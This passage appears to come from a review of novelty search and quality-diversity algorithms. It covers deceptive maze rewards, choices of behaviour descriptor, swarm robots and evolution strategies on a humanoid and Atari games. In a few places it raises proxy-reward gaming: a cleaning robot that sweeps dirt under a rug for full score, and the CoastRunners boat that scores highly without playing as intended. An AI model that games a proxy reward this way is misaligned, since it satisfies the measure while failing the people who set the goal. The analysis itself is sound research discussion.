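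*Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student paper, reports the opposite result on a different walking task, with NEAT following the reward beating novelty search by a substantial margin in every experiment. The paper describes its results as not entirely consistent, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that novelty search helps with walking robots in general.

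### Repeating the experiments

Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 without NEAT. As Lehman and Stanley describe it, Mouret used an algorithm that can rank candidates on several scores at once, did not specifically protect genetic variety, and started from random networks instead of minimal ones. Novelty alone still found solutions fastest. This suggests that the maze results don't depend on NEAT trying simple networks first, which was one of Lehman and Stanley's two reasons for expecting novelty search to be feasible.

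Mouret also found that combining novelty with closeness to the goal produced more exact solutions. Novelty search does not reward improvements to a solution it has already found, and Lehman and Stanley suggest tuning its most promising results with an ordinary optimiser.

Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009), in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, studied networks that can learn during their lifetimes. They used a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left or right turn. If the reward is usually on the left but sometimes moves, a robot that always turns left does fairly well without learning anything. A robot with a half-formed ability to learn may do worse, so selection on reward tends to settle on always turning left. Risi and colleagues could adjust how deceptive their maze was. Novelty search significantly outperformed selection on reward because, they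 argue, it encourages adaptive behaviour.

Lehman and Stanley also report that novelty search worked better than reward-following for evolving computer programs, including on a standard benchmark in which an artificial ant looks for food. That result is less secure, because other researchers found that scoring programs by the amount of food eaten worked better overall on the ant benchmark than scoring them by novelty.

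A robot can solve a maze without learning anything useful elsewhere. In *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, Velez and Clune (2014) tested for more general skills by moving networks that had solved the hard maze into a new one. They measured how much of the new maze the robots covered and how far they got from the start, and took the same measurements for control groups that included networks from an objective-driven search. They concluded that novelty search produces general exploration skills. General skills of another kind would be more surprising, because novelty search selects for reaching new places.

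### Longer routes and random mazes

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) reports the largest rerun, in which each method was run 100 times on the original mazes and on two longer ones with more dead ends. On the medium maze, novelty search needed 19,814 evaluations on average and reward-following needed 48,186, close to the original figures. In 29 runs on this maze, reward-following reached the limit of 75,000 evaluations without solving it.

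Novelty search solved the hard maze in 93 runs. Reward-following quickly produced robots that stopped about 40 units from the goal, but on average it improved no further. The shortest route through that maze is 360 units. Novelty search also solved two new mazes, with shortest routes of 442 and 552 units, in 85 and 48 runs respectively. Reward-following never solved either, even with 250,000 evaluations per run.

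Gravina and colleagues designed these tests for their own method, *surprise search*, which rewards robots for ending up somewhere other than where the program expects. It works like this:

1. Group the robots' final positions into clusters in each of the last two generations.
2. Assume each cluster will keep moving in the same direction by the same amount, and predict where it will be next.
3. Score each new robot by its distance from the nearest prediction or two.

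If a cluster has moved from 10 to 14 along a corridor, the program predicts it will move to 18 next. With no other predictions nearby, a robot that ends at 18 scores 0 and one that ends at 10 scores 8, even though the search has already reached that point. Novelty search would give the second robot a low score.

Surprise search solved the two new mazes in 99 and 67 runs, more than novelty search in both. Gravina and colleagues had tuned two settings for surprise search on these mazes but only one for novelty search, which may account for some of the lead. They also tried a version with no predictions and no archive, which rewarded distance from the clusters in the current population. It solved the new mazes in 88 and 39 runs, about as many as novelty search. Together with Lehman and Stanley's result for the small archive, this suggests that keeping a record of old behaviours matters less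 in these mazes than differing from the current population.

All four mazes were built to be deceptive. Gravina and colleagues also generated 60 mazes with a program that repeatedly divides a square with walls, leaving a randomly placed gap in each wall. They kept the settings fixed this time and ran each method 50 times per maze. Novelty search succeeded in more runs than reward-following on 40 percent of the mazes, succeeded in fewer on 15 percent, and tied on the rest. It needed 76,225 evaluations on average, compared with 84,398 for reward-following and 71,865 for surprise search. Novelty search thus needed about 10 percent fewer evaluations than reward-following, whereas on the medium maze it needed nearly 60 percent fewer.

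When mazes are not designed to trap reward-following, novelty search still outperforms it, but by a much smaller margin. Many of the mazes that were hard for reward-following were also hard for novelty search. Gravina and colleagues measured a maze's deceptiveness by how often reward-following failed on it, and novelty search succeeded steadily less often as that failure rate rose.

### A larger space of solutions

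Mazes also have relatively few places for a robot to end up. In 2011 Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez tested novelty search on a task with a much larger space of possible solutions, and found that selecting for novelty alone worked no better than selecting for the task score. This fits Lehman and Stanley's finding that novelty search rarely solved the hard maze once they had removed some of its outer walls. They also doubted it would suit tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like a wall or the laws of physics limits the possible behaviours.

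Cuccu and Gomez had more success when they used novelty to keep an ordinary search varied. According to *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on combining the two approaches, they merged novelty and the task score into a single function, with a setting for how much novelty counts. Novelty plays a smaller role here than in the hard maze, where novelty search solved the problem on its own.

Lehman and Stanley wrote that it would be a mistake to read their results as an ordinary contest between methods, and that they "would be remiss" if readers concluded that novelty search was "better". Their point was that search can use many kinds of information besides progress towards an objective. The last line of their paper, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them," is much bolder.

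### Keeping the reward but splitting it up

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, challenge that line directly. They kept the reward, split it into parts, and used *lexicase selection*, an existing method for choosing parents when there are many scores:

1. Put the parts of the reward in a random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that score highest on the first part.
3. Of those, keep only the ones that score highest on the second part, and continue until one candidate is left or the parts run out.
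4. Shuffle the parts again to choose the next parent.

One of the tasks Boldi and colleagues used was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit every square of the board exactly once. The score is the number of squares it visits before breaking a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares is nearly perfect by that measure but may look nothing like a complete one. The researchers divided the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and counted the visited squares in each region separately.

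Suppose one tour visits 10 squares in each quarter of the board, and another visits all 16 squares in one quarter but only 4 in the other three combined. The totals are 40 and 20, so a search that uses the total will always prefer the first tour. Under lexicase selection with four parts, the second tour wins whenever its best quarter is considered first, which happens one time in four. The search can therefore keep a tour that is bad overall but has solved one part of the problem.

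Boldi and colleagues compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, which used the knight's final square as its descriptor. When the reward was split into 16 or 64 parts, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites. They also tried a version of the deceptive maze in which the reward at each step was the robot's progress towards the goal. The total over a run equals the starting distance from the goal minus the final distance, so it ranks robots in the same way as Lehman and Stanley's reward. Selection on the total never solved the maze. MAP-Elites solved it, but lexicase selection on the split reward solved it sooner.

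In the maze experiments, the reward was first split by where the robot earned it. Splitting it by time instead, for example into the four quarters of a run, worked about as well and requires no knowledge of the maze. This suggests that the method does not depend on using regions of the maze as a behavior descriptor.

The evidence is more limited than for the original mazes, with only 10 runs per method and no direct comparison with novelty search. Lexicase selection was also less reliable when exploration itself was the goal. In a maze where the aim was to reach as many places as possible with little energy, its coverage depended on how Boldi and colleagues split the reward. Still, the experiments make it hard to argue that designers must abandon the reward when a task is deceptive, because part of the trouble in the maze was that the reward reduced everything a robot did to a single number.

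### The right goal in every case

In all of these mazes, the reward was highest at the real goal and the program checked success directly. The experiments therefore test the effects of deceptive rewards, but not of wrong ones.

Suppose Lehman and Stanley had entered the wrong coordinates for the goal, and both the reward and the final check used them. Novelty search would probably have been as good at reaching the wrong spot as the right one, and the program would then have stopped and reported success. Splitting the reward into parts wouldn't have helped either, because every part would have measured progress towards the wrong place.

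The walking-robot experiment comes slightly closer to testing a proxy. Distance was both the reward and the measure of success, so a robot that covered ground in some useless way would have counted as a good result for either method. Gait was the only aspect of behaviour compared without relying on distance, and novelty search produced better gaits. But a good walk also covered more distance than a lunge, so this reward too favoured roughly the right behaviour and was only bad at guiding the search towards it.

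## Experiments that change the behaviour descriptor

Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs with the robot's final position as its descriptor. The descriptor could instead have been the whole route, the rough area where the robot stopped, or only its score. Several experiments vary the descriptor while keeping the task and algorithm the same, and some of the resulting differences are nearly as large as the difference between novelty search and reward-following.

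### Changing what counts as different in the hard maze

Lehman and Stanley tested whether recording too much detail would make the search use up its evaluations on routes that differ in unimportant ways. They recorded the robot's position several times during a run instead of once at the end, taking up to 200 samples, which makes a descriptor of 400 numbers. Even with 200 samples, novelty search solved the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of performance.

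They credit this to NEAT, which tries simple behaviours before erratic ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, add that a search can be useful without filling a vast space, because rewarding the largest differences spreads candidates loosely across it. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, also point out that most combinations of measurements never occur, because a robot can't jump across a room between two measurements and so each one limits the next.

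Lehman and Stanley also tested less detailed descriptors by laying a grid over the maze and giving all robots that finished in the same square the same descriptor. They used 24 grids, ranging from two squares a side to about 17 million, and did 40 runs on each. They restarted any run that had not solved the maze after 500,000 evaluations, which happened in only four of the 960 runs. Performance suffered only on the two coarsest grids. It was worst on the four-by-four grid, where runs needed 117,107 evaluations on average. That is about three times the original figure, but following the reward usually doesn't solve this maze.

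A coarse grid does little harm because it treats robots that finished near each other as the same. Robots at opposite ends of the maze still count as different, and whenever one reaches a new square, the search shifts towards that square.

Using the reward value itself as the descriptor hurt performance much more, and novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. The reward measures only closeness to the goal, so robots that finish at the same distance from it count as the same, even if one is stuck in a cul-de-sac and another is well along the real route. If the search has already collected the stuck robot, the other one earns little novelty and probably won't breed.

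That is still better than reward-following, which solved it in three or four (the paper gives both figures). Both methods have the same information about each robot, but a search for new reward values also keeps robots with unusually low rewards, and in a deceptive maze some of these are on the right path.

Lehman and Stanley conclude that there is no general answer to how much a descriptor should merge different behaviours. Merging is harmful if it hides stepping stones, but it probably helps if the merged behaviours differ only in ways irrelevant to the task.

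### When the space of behaviours has no edge

Lehman and Stanley also removed two of the maze's outer walls, so a robot could keep earning novelty in the empty field outside without learning to steer around walls. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs and reward-following solved it in 2, which is not a significant difference.

*Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010) presents a fix for novelty search called *minimal-criteria novelty search*. The designers set a condition, and any candidate that fails it gets a novelty score of zero. In the open maze, the condition could be that the robot finishes inside the maze. The idea comes from biology, where all organisms have to survive and reproduce but do so in very different ways. In two maze experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or reward-following.

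A minimal criterion adds a different kind of knowledge from a descriptor. Choosing the robot's final position as the descriptor implies that position matters, but not that any position is better than another. Requiring the robot to finish inside the maze also implies that positions outside it are worthless. This is a much cruder version of the value judgements in a reward.

Setting a condition that candidates must meet can fail in some of the same ways as a reward. Gomes and colleagues note that a condition that is too strict may rule out the stepping stones to some solutions. They add that if no candidate in the first generation meets it, all of them score zero and the search is effectively random, so the designers may first have to evolve a candidate that passes. Even then, most of that candidate's mutated copies may fail the condition, which wastes evaluations.

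To get around this, Gomes and colleagues had earlier proposed a progressive version in which candidates must reach a minimum reward that rises during the run. It found higher-scoring candidates than several other algorithms while keeping a variety of behaviours. But the rising minimum gradually turns novelty search back into a search for high rewards. If the reward is a flawed proxy, the search will increasingly discard candidates that do the job well but score badly.

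Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, kept the minimal criteria and dropped the descriptor and the archive. They evolved mazes and robots together, and a single run produced a wide range of mazes and robots that could solve them. Designers no longer have to decide which behaviours count as different, but they still have to decide which are acceptable.

### Candidates with the same prospects

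The advice not to hide stepping stones is hard to follow without a way to recognise them. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson proposed judging a candidate by its *descendant fitness probability*, the probability that its descendant will have a particular score after a given number of generations. They counted only descendants produced by mutation, not crossover, so that this probability would not depend on the rest of the population.

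Let G(x, y, K) be the probability that candidate x has descendant y after K generations. For K = 0 it is 1 if x and y are the same candidate and 0 otherwise. After that,

G(x, y, K) = Σ G(x, z, K − 1) · P(z → y), summed over all candidates z,

where P(z → y) is the probability that a mutation turns z into y. The descendant fitness probability of x for a score f is the sum of G(x, y, K) over every y that scores f. Two candidates have the same prospects if these probabilities match for every score and every number of generations.

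Kistemaker and Whiteson illustrate this with a four-by-four grid. Each square is a candidate, and its score is 6 minus the number of steps to the best square, the corner (3, 3). The opposite corner, (0, 0), therefore scores 0. A mutation leaves a candidate where it is or moves it to an adjacent square, with every possible outcome equally likely.

Suppose adjacent squares are those that share a side. A candidate at (1, 0) can stay there and score 1, move to (0, 0) and score 0, or move to (2, 0) or (1, 1) and score 2. Its child scores 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. The candidate at (0, 1) is the mirror image of the one at (1, 0) across the diagonal, so it has the same probabilities in this and every later generation. The candidate at (0, 0) has different probabilities because its child cannot score 2.

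Candidates with equal scores can also differ in their chances of producing a higher-scoring child. Both (2, 0) and (1, 1) score 2, but the child of (2, 0) scores 3 with probability ½, compared with ⅖ for the child of (1, 1). This is a small example of the problem Lehman and Stanley had when they used the reward as the descriptor.

A pair of candidates can now stand in one of four relations, depending on whether they share a descriptor and whether they share their prospects:

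| | Same prospects | Different prospects |
|---|---|---|
| **Different descriptors** | overdiscrimination, as when (3, 0) and (0, 3) count as different | discrimination |
| **Same descriptor** | weak aliasing, as when (1, 0) and (0, 1) count as the same | strong aliasing, as when (0, 0) and (1, 0) count as the same |

Weak aliasing should be harmless because the search loses nothing by ignoring one of two candidates with identical prospects. Kistemaker and Whiteson predicted that replacing overdiscrimination with weak aliasing would speed up the search. They expected strong aliasing to help only if it merged candidates that had similar prospects but had previously had very different descriptors.

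### Folding the grid

They tested this on a 100-by-100 grid, using a simple evolutionary algorithm instead of NEAT. All candidates start in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner, and a mutation moves a candidate by up to three squares in each direction. Each version had 70 runs of up to two million evaluations.

In the first test, a candidate consisted of four points on the grid, but only one of them had to reach the goal. When the descriptor included all four, 29 of the 70 runs failed. When it left out one of the irrelevant points, 21 failed. With only the relevant point in the descriptor, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average.

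Half of that effort was still redundant, because mirror-image squares on either side of the diagonal from start to goal offer the same chance of reaching the goal. Kistemaker and Whiteson therefore gave both squares in each pair the same descriptor, which reduced the average number of evaluations to 27,427.

Folding along the other diagonal makes the descriptor space just as small, but only 6 of the 70 runs found the goal. This fold puts the goal corner on top of the starting corner. A candidate near the goal therefore has nearly the same descriptor as the first candidates in the run, and any candidate that crosses the fold seems to be returning to places the search has already visited. So whether a smaller descriptor space helps depends on which candidates the designer merges.

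Kistemaker and Whiteson also repeated the coarse-grid experiment under these simpler conditions. Merging neighbouring squares into larger cells never made the search faster, since novelty search already treats neighbours as similar. It made the search slower once the cells were larger than a typical mutation. With mutations of up to 3 squares, performance dropped when the cells grew from 2 squares wide to 5, and with mutations of up to 12, it dropped only when they grew from 10 to 20. Inside a cell every candidate looks the same, so the search moves at random until one crosses the border, which is unlikely when mutations are small. This may be why Lehman and Stanley's maze results got worse only on the coarsest grids.

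The evidence about merging candidates whose prospects are only similar is weaker. Kistemaker and Whiteson added a wall to a smaller grid, so that some mirror-image squares no longer had the same prospects. Merging only the pairs least affected by the wall cut the search effort by more than half. Merging the badly affected pairs as well seemed to give slightly worse results, as they had predicted, but the difference was not significant.

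### A maze that broke the pattern

Nobody can calculate these prospects in a real task, because anyone who knew every candidate's prospects would also know its score and would not need to search. Kistemaker and Whiteson therefore tested their idea indirectly on robot mazes, by comparing a descriptor that recorded only the robot's final position with one that recorded its position at eight points during the run.

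The researchers assumed that robots with similar final positions have similar prospects, because the score depends only on where the robot finishes. To estimate how much the other seven positions added, they measured how closely those positions correlated with the final one. If the correlation is high, robots that finish near each other mostly took similar paths, so dropping the earlier positions merges robots that already looked alike and shouldn't save much effort. If the correlation is low, using only the final position should work better than using all eight.

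The original mazes fitted this prediction. In the hard maze the correlation was high and the two descriptors worked equally well. In the medium maze it was lower, and final position alone was faster. This gives another explanation of why Lehman and Stanley could use 400 numbers in the hard maze without harm, which is that the extra numbers may have added little new information. If so, the result is weaker evidence about NEAT and might not carry over to other tasks.

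Kistemaker and Whiteson tried several other mazes, and the results matched the prediction in all but one, a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors. The correlation there was 0.55, only slightly higher than in the medium maze, so final position alone should have been the better descriptor, but it was substantially worse.

When Kistemaker and Whiteson looked at the routes, they found that many robots had got stuck in the corridors, arriving in different ways but finishing in almost the same place. They suggest that the whole route may affect a robot's prospects in this maze, so recording only the final position failed to distinguish robots that should have been kept separate. That is plausible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. If it's right, the theory still holds, but even two researchers studying descriptors could not tell in advance which one would suit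 a simple maze.

### Robots that share a charger

Gomes and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated robot swarms, with features that sounded relevant. Five robots share a charging station that holds one robot at a time. A full battery lasts 100 to 200 seconds, depending on how fast the robot moves, and a run lasts 250 seconds, so every robot has to recharge at least once. The reward is 0.9 times the share of robots that survive plus 0.1 times their average energy.

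This reward is deceptive because a swarm that stands still saves energy and scores slightly better than one that wastes it, but none of its robots ever finds the charger. Another dead end is a swarm in which one robot occupies the charger throughout while the rest run out of power. Reward-following came close to the maximum score in 10 of 30 runs, but in another 10 it never produced a swarm in which even one robot reliably survived.

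Gomes and colleagues tested novelty search with two descriptors. The simple one consisted of two numbers, how many robots survived and the average energy of those still running. With it, novelty search scored significantly higher than reward-following, and four or five robots usually survived in its best solutions. These two numbers are almost the same as the two parts of the reward. Using the reward as a descriptor had worked badly in the hard maze, where it was a single number that grouped very different robots together. Here, keeping the two parts separate preserved more of the differences that mattered.

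The other descriptor added the robots' average speed and their average distance from the charger. Both matter for survival, since speed drains the battery and a robot must reach the charger to refill it. Yet the scores were significantly lower than with the simple descriptor. Finding a new combination of speed and distance is easy and doesn't require any robot to survive, so that is where the search put its effort. In nearly all the regions it explored, at most one robot survived. (The scores were still rising when the runs ended, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.)

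Adding features sometimes helps. In a second task, seven robots had to gather, and Gomes and colleagues combined two descriptors that had worked separately. One recorded the robots' average distance from the centre of the swarm every five seconds, and the other the number of clusters they formed. The combined descriptor had 100 numbers instead of 50 and gave slightly better results. The two features are closely related, because robots scattered into many clusters are also far from the swarm's centre, so the search could not make progress on one while neglecting the other.

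The choice of descriptor also affected which solutions the search found. When the descriptor was distance from the centre, many swarms used the walls to gather, while robots tended to follow one another in a line when it was the number of clusters. Reward-following nearly always produced the same strategy, in which the robots drove in large circles and stopped when they met. In the charging task, one of the most interesting strategies was for a robot to recharge, move a short distance away and wait almost motionless until it needed power again. This strategy appeared less often with the simple descriptor, which did not include speed and so could not distinguish it from strategies in which the robot moved more.

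### Variety that doesn't lead anywhere

Designers often want a collection of solutions that differ in a particular way, such as walking creatures of many heights and masses, but that kind of difference may not help the search.

In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh and colleagues use the "alignment" of a descriptor to mean how much finding new values of it tends to lead to better performance. This report calls it *descriptor-quality match*. They suggest two signs of a good match. Each descriptor value should have a narrow range of quality scores, and neighbouring values should have similar best scores. Final position in a maze shows both signs if quality is closeness to the goal.

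These signs aren't enough, though. The reward itself, used as a descriptor, would show them perfectly because each value goes with exactly one score, but it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A descriptor also has to separate candidates with different prospects, which these signs don't measure.

Pugh and colleagues compared final position with a descriptor they deliberately chose to be a bad match for the task. They divided each run into five equal periods and recorded whether the robot had mostly faced north, east, south or west in each. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviours, and a robot could produce all of them without ever reaching the goal.

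They tested 15 methods, with 20 runs of each on three mazes. One method followed the reward. Ten paired one of five algorithms (novelty search, novelty search with local competition, MAP-Elites and two variants of MAP-Elites) with one of the two descriptors. The other four used both descriptors at once. Every method solved the smallest maze in every run. The two larger mazes, which they called gauntlets, had several routes to the goal, each as long as a series of ordinary deceptive mazes. The time limit in these mazes was too short for a robot to recover from a wrong turn.

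On both gauntlets, every method that used final position got significantly further than reward-following, and every method that used only the facing direction did significantly worse. Only one of the facing-direction methods found any solutions on the harder gauntlet, and it found two in 20 runs. Adding a quality score didn't make up for the bad descriptor, because closeness to the goal is deceptive in these mazes even among robots of the same kind.

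These experiments are the clearest evidence that ignoring the reward isn't enough for novelty search to overcome deception. The descriptor also has to direct the search towards behaviours that help reach the goal, and a bad descriptor can produce worse results than the deceptive reward did.

### Two descriptors at once

Besides testing whether robots reached the goal, Pugh and colleagues measured how well each method collected robots that faced in different directions. To calculate this measure, the *QD-score*, they divided descriptor space into cells and added up the quality of the best robot found in each. Empty cells count as zero. If three cells hold robots with scores of 900, 400 and 0 and a fourth is empty, the QD-score is 1,300. The score can rise when the search fills a new cell or finds a better robot for an old one.

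In the small maze a perfect robot scored 1,000, so the maximum over the 1,024 cells was 1,024,000. To keep deception out of the measurement, Pugh and colleagues calculated quality from the shortest route a robot could drive to the goal. None of the search methods had access to this figure.

MAP-Elites with the facing-direction descriptor usually scored above 950,000 in the small maze, but three runs scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. These runs had filled every cell, so their diversity was at its maximum when measured by the number of filled cells. Many of the cells held robots that turned in the required directions while driving around inside the first dead end.

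On the hardest maze, searching for different facing directions was no longer the best way to find robots that faced different ways. Methods that used only final position had significantly higher QD-scores, even though the QD-score was based on facing direction. The robots they found happened to face in many directions, and more of them made progress through the maze.

Relying on this sort of accident isn't very satisfactory, so Pugh and colleagues gave the search both descriptors. Their most successful version gives each robot three scores:

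1. the novelty of its final position, compared with an archive of final positions;
2. the novelty of its facing directions, compared with a separate archive;
3. the share of robots with similar facing directions that finish further from the goal.

It then combines the three scores with a Pareto ranking, as in ordinary local competition. The score for final position moves the search through the maze, the score for facing direction produces the variety the designers want, and the third score improves each kind of robot.

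This method was among the best on QD-score in all three mazes. It reached high scores faster than local competition based on final position alone, which eventually caught up on the hardest maze. But when the only aim was to solve the hardest maze, novelty search and local competition did significantly better with final position alone than with the extra descriptor.

MAP-Elites can use two descriptors in a similar way by keeping two grids and trying each new robot in both. Combining the descriptors into one grid would require far more cells. Separate grids of 1,024 and 1,000 cells have 2,024 cells in total, but a combined grid would have over a million.

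This repair requires at least one well-matched descriptor. Pugh and colleagues suggest testing a candidate by running plain novelty search with it and checking that the search does better than reward-following. This is sensible, but it takes extra runs and a reliable way to measure which search did better.

### How much the designer has to know

Novelty search was supposed to spare designers from describing the path to the goal. Kistemaker and Whiteson find it ironic that the method "relies on a form of prior knowledge that is inherently connected to" the score it ignores. They think that finding a good descriptor may be as difficult as solving the original problem, and that novelty search is not so different from other methods in its use of prior knowledge.

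The same paper also includes the reply, repeated by Gomes and colleagues, that a designer needs to know only which features affect the score, not how they affect it. In the maze, someone choosing a descriptor only has to say that location matters, while someone designing a reward also has to say which locations are better.

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 mazes with random walls, starting points and goals, and evolved small programs to drive a robot through them. They used the robot's final position as the descriptor in every maze. Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than reward-following or random selection, although all three methods did worse as the routes got longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the longest. Since the same descriptor works wherever the goal is, it can't contain much information about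 the goal's location.

However, final position in a maze is a favourable case. The features in the charging task mattered for survival and still made the search worse. To avoid this, the designers would have had to foresee that a swarm can vary its speed and distance from the charger without keeping any robot alive. In the star maze, knowing that only the final position affected the score led to the wrong descriptor. The fold that more than halved the search effort in Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid world depended on knowing which corner held the goal.

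So the reply is right that a descriptor can require much less knowledge than a reward, but knowing which features matter is not always enough. The designer also needs some idea of which differences lead to further progress and which ones the search can accumulate without making progress. When the reward is deceptive, designers can recognise success, so they can learn this by trying several descriptors and keeping the one that works.

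Trial and error is a less reliable way to choose a descriptor when the reward is a proxy. Designers who compare descriptors by proxy score will prefer whichever one helps the search find high scores, regardless of how the agents earn them. Pugh and colleagues could avoid this because they knew the true distance to the goal and kept it hidden from the search. Designers who had such a measure for a real task would probably use it as the reward.

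Kistemaker and Whiteson's standard has the same limitation, because it defines a candidate's prospects by the score. Suppose the household robot's proxy gave no bonus for finishing early, so the robot that bins the dirt and the one that sweeps it under the rug both scored 10. If their descendants also had the same chances of reaching each score, the two robots would be equivalent under the theory and should have the same descriptor. Sharing a descriptor would probably help the search find a 10-scoring robot sooner, but nothing in the search would favour keeping the one that actually cleans.

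## Experiments with deep reinforcement learning agents

The controllers in the maze and walking experiments had at most a few hundred connections, and random mutation changed them a little at a time. Reinforcement learning now usually trains much larger networks, adjusting all the weights together by following a gradient. Novelty search might not work for these networks, because a large network has many more ways to behave differently without making progress on the task, and a complicated task may have no descriptor as convenient as the robot's final position.

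### Following a gradient towards novelty

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined novelty search with *evolution strategies*, a training method that works more like gradient descent than its name suggests. In its ordinary form it goes like this:

1. Take the network's current weights θ and make n copies, adding random noise σεᵢ to the weights of each.
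2. Run every copy and record its reward.
3. Move θ towards the noise that earned high rewards and away from the noise that earned low ones.

To search for novelty, they put each copy's novelty where its reward would go:

new θ = θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ N(θ + σεᵢ, A) · εᵢ

α is the step size, and N is the copy's novelty compared with the archive A. Suppose the network has a single weight, σ is 1, and there are two copies, one with noise +1 and novelty 6 and the other with noise −1 and novelty 2. The sum is 6 − 2 = 4. Dividing it by nσ = 2 gives 2, so the weight goes up. Once the archive contains the behaviours that higher weights produce, their novelty falls and the next step may go the other way.

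Conti and colleagues trained several networks side by side with a shared archive. At each step the program picks one to update, favouring those with more novel behaviour.

They also tried two ways of mixing novelty with reward. The fixed mix gives them equal weight, after converting both to ranks so that the one with the larger numbers doesn't dominate. The adaptive mix weights each copy by

w · reward + (1 − w) · novelty,

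where w starts at 1, so that at first only the reward counts. If 50 generations pass without a new best reward, w drops by 0.05. When a new best appears, w goes back up by 0.05.

Every version, including the one that follows only novelty, chooses its final network by highest average reward during training. This is sensible if the behaviour that maximises the reward is the one the designers want.

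### A humanoid in front of a trap

The first test used a simulated humanoid with 17 motor commands. Its network had about 167,000 weights, orders of magnitude more than any network previously trained with novelty search. On open ground, Conti and colleagues rewarded the humanoid for distance from the start and for staying upright, and penalised it for wasted energy and hard impacts. In a second version, they put a small three-sided enclosure just in front of the humanoid and rewarded only distance travelled forwards. In both versions, the descriptor was the humanoid's final position.

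The table gives the median score of the best network from each run, over 10 runs for the humanoid and 5 for each of three Atari games.

| | Reward only | Novelty only | Fixed mix | Adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, open ground | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
| Humanoid, trap | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250.0 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 |
| Seaquest | 960.0 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960.0 |
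| Zaxxon | 9,885.0 | 1,761.9 | 6,723.3 | 7,303.3 |

With the trap in place, the humanoid trained only on reward walked into it in all 10 runs and never got out. Trained only on novelty, it got past the trap but then progressed slowly. Both mixtures of reward and novelty did better than either alone. With the adaptive mixture, the humanoid first walked into the trap, because training began with reward alone, and got out as the weight on novelty grew.

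So the maze result carries over to a much larger network trained by gradient estimates. On open ground, the humanoid still learned to walk from novelty alone, but it scored about a quarter less than when it followed the reward. Conti and colleagues point out that a humanoid has to walk to reach new places, so the descriptor suits the task, but it doesn't account for energy or impacts.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of novelty from the effect of training five networks at once. When some of the five got stuck in the trap, positions there stopped being novel, and the program spent more of its updates on the networks that had found a way round.

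In both versions, the behavior that maximized the reward was roughly what the designers wanted. In the version with the trap, that meant getting as far forward as possible, and the same distance was the measure of success.

### Twelve Atari games

A position on the ground is not a meaningful descriptor for most video games, so Conti and colleagues used the console's memory instead. An Atari 2600 stores its whole state in 128 numbers, and the descriptor lists all of them at every time step of a game. The networks received only the screen images as input.

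Ordinary evolution strategies had stalled early in five of the 12 games. The fixed mix scored higher in all five, although the gain was under 5 percent in Freeway and Beam Rider. It scored lower in six of the other seven games, and every version scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Novelty alone scored higher than reward alone in only two games. The adaptive mix did best overall, scoring higher than reward alone in eight games and lower in two.

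The game Seaquest has a deceptive reward. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, but surfacing means giving up points for a while. Training on reward alone produced an agent that dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up. Agents trained on novelty alone learned to surface in all five runs but weren't very good at shooting. Agents trained on a fixed mix of reward and novelty learned to do both.

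The adaptive mix failed in Seaquest because it adapted too slowly. Training lasted 200 generations, and w could drop by only 0.05 every 50 generations, so it could not fall below 0.8. When Conti and colleagues let w change every 10 generations, the adaptive mix did as well as the fixed one. Researchers who use an adaptive method therefore still have to decide how long a plateau must last before it counts as a dead end.

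With the memory descriptor, longer games also tend to count as more novel, because the distance between two games is a sum over time steps. This bias may have created some of the pressure to surface, since a submarine that surfaces survives longer. Conti and colleagues say that the bias raises scores in some games and has no effect or even does harm in others.

The reward in these games was the game's score, and the experiment had no other measure of good play. That seems fine for Seaquest, since an agent that surfaces and shoots well is playing as intended. But the CoastRunners boat also scored highly, and a comparison of scores alone would have counted it as a success.

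### Moving away from the exit

Segal and Sipper (2022), in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*, returned to a maze, using networks with two layers of 256 units. An obstacle forms a pocket between the agent and the exit, so the agent must first move away from the exit to get around the obstacle. The descriptor is again the agent's final position.

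The method combines selection for novelty and reward by dividing the offspring between them instead of adding the scores. A share γ of each new generation comes from the most novel agents, and the rest comes from those with the highest reward. This share starts at 0.75, rises by 0.1 after a generation in which reward does not improve, and falls by 0.1 after one in which it does.

At every step, the deceptive reward subtracts the agent's distance from the exit, and it adds 10,000 when the agent gets out. A genetic algorithm that selected on reward did badly, much as following the reward had in the hard maze. Novelty search got round the obstacle fastest but then stopped improving, because a quicker route to the exit ends in the same place and so isn't novel. The adaptive method took slightly longer to find the exit but kept improving afterwards and finished ahead of both.

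Under the sparse reward, the agent loses one point per step wherever it is, so every agent that fails to get out within 500 steps scores −500. This reward gives no guidance until an agent reaches the exit, though it isn't deceptive. The adaptive method learned faster than the genetic algorithm here but did not find a better final solution. It improved a little after novelty search had levelled off.

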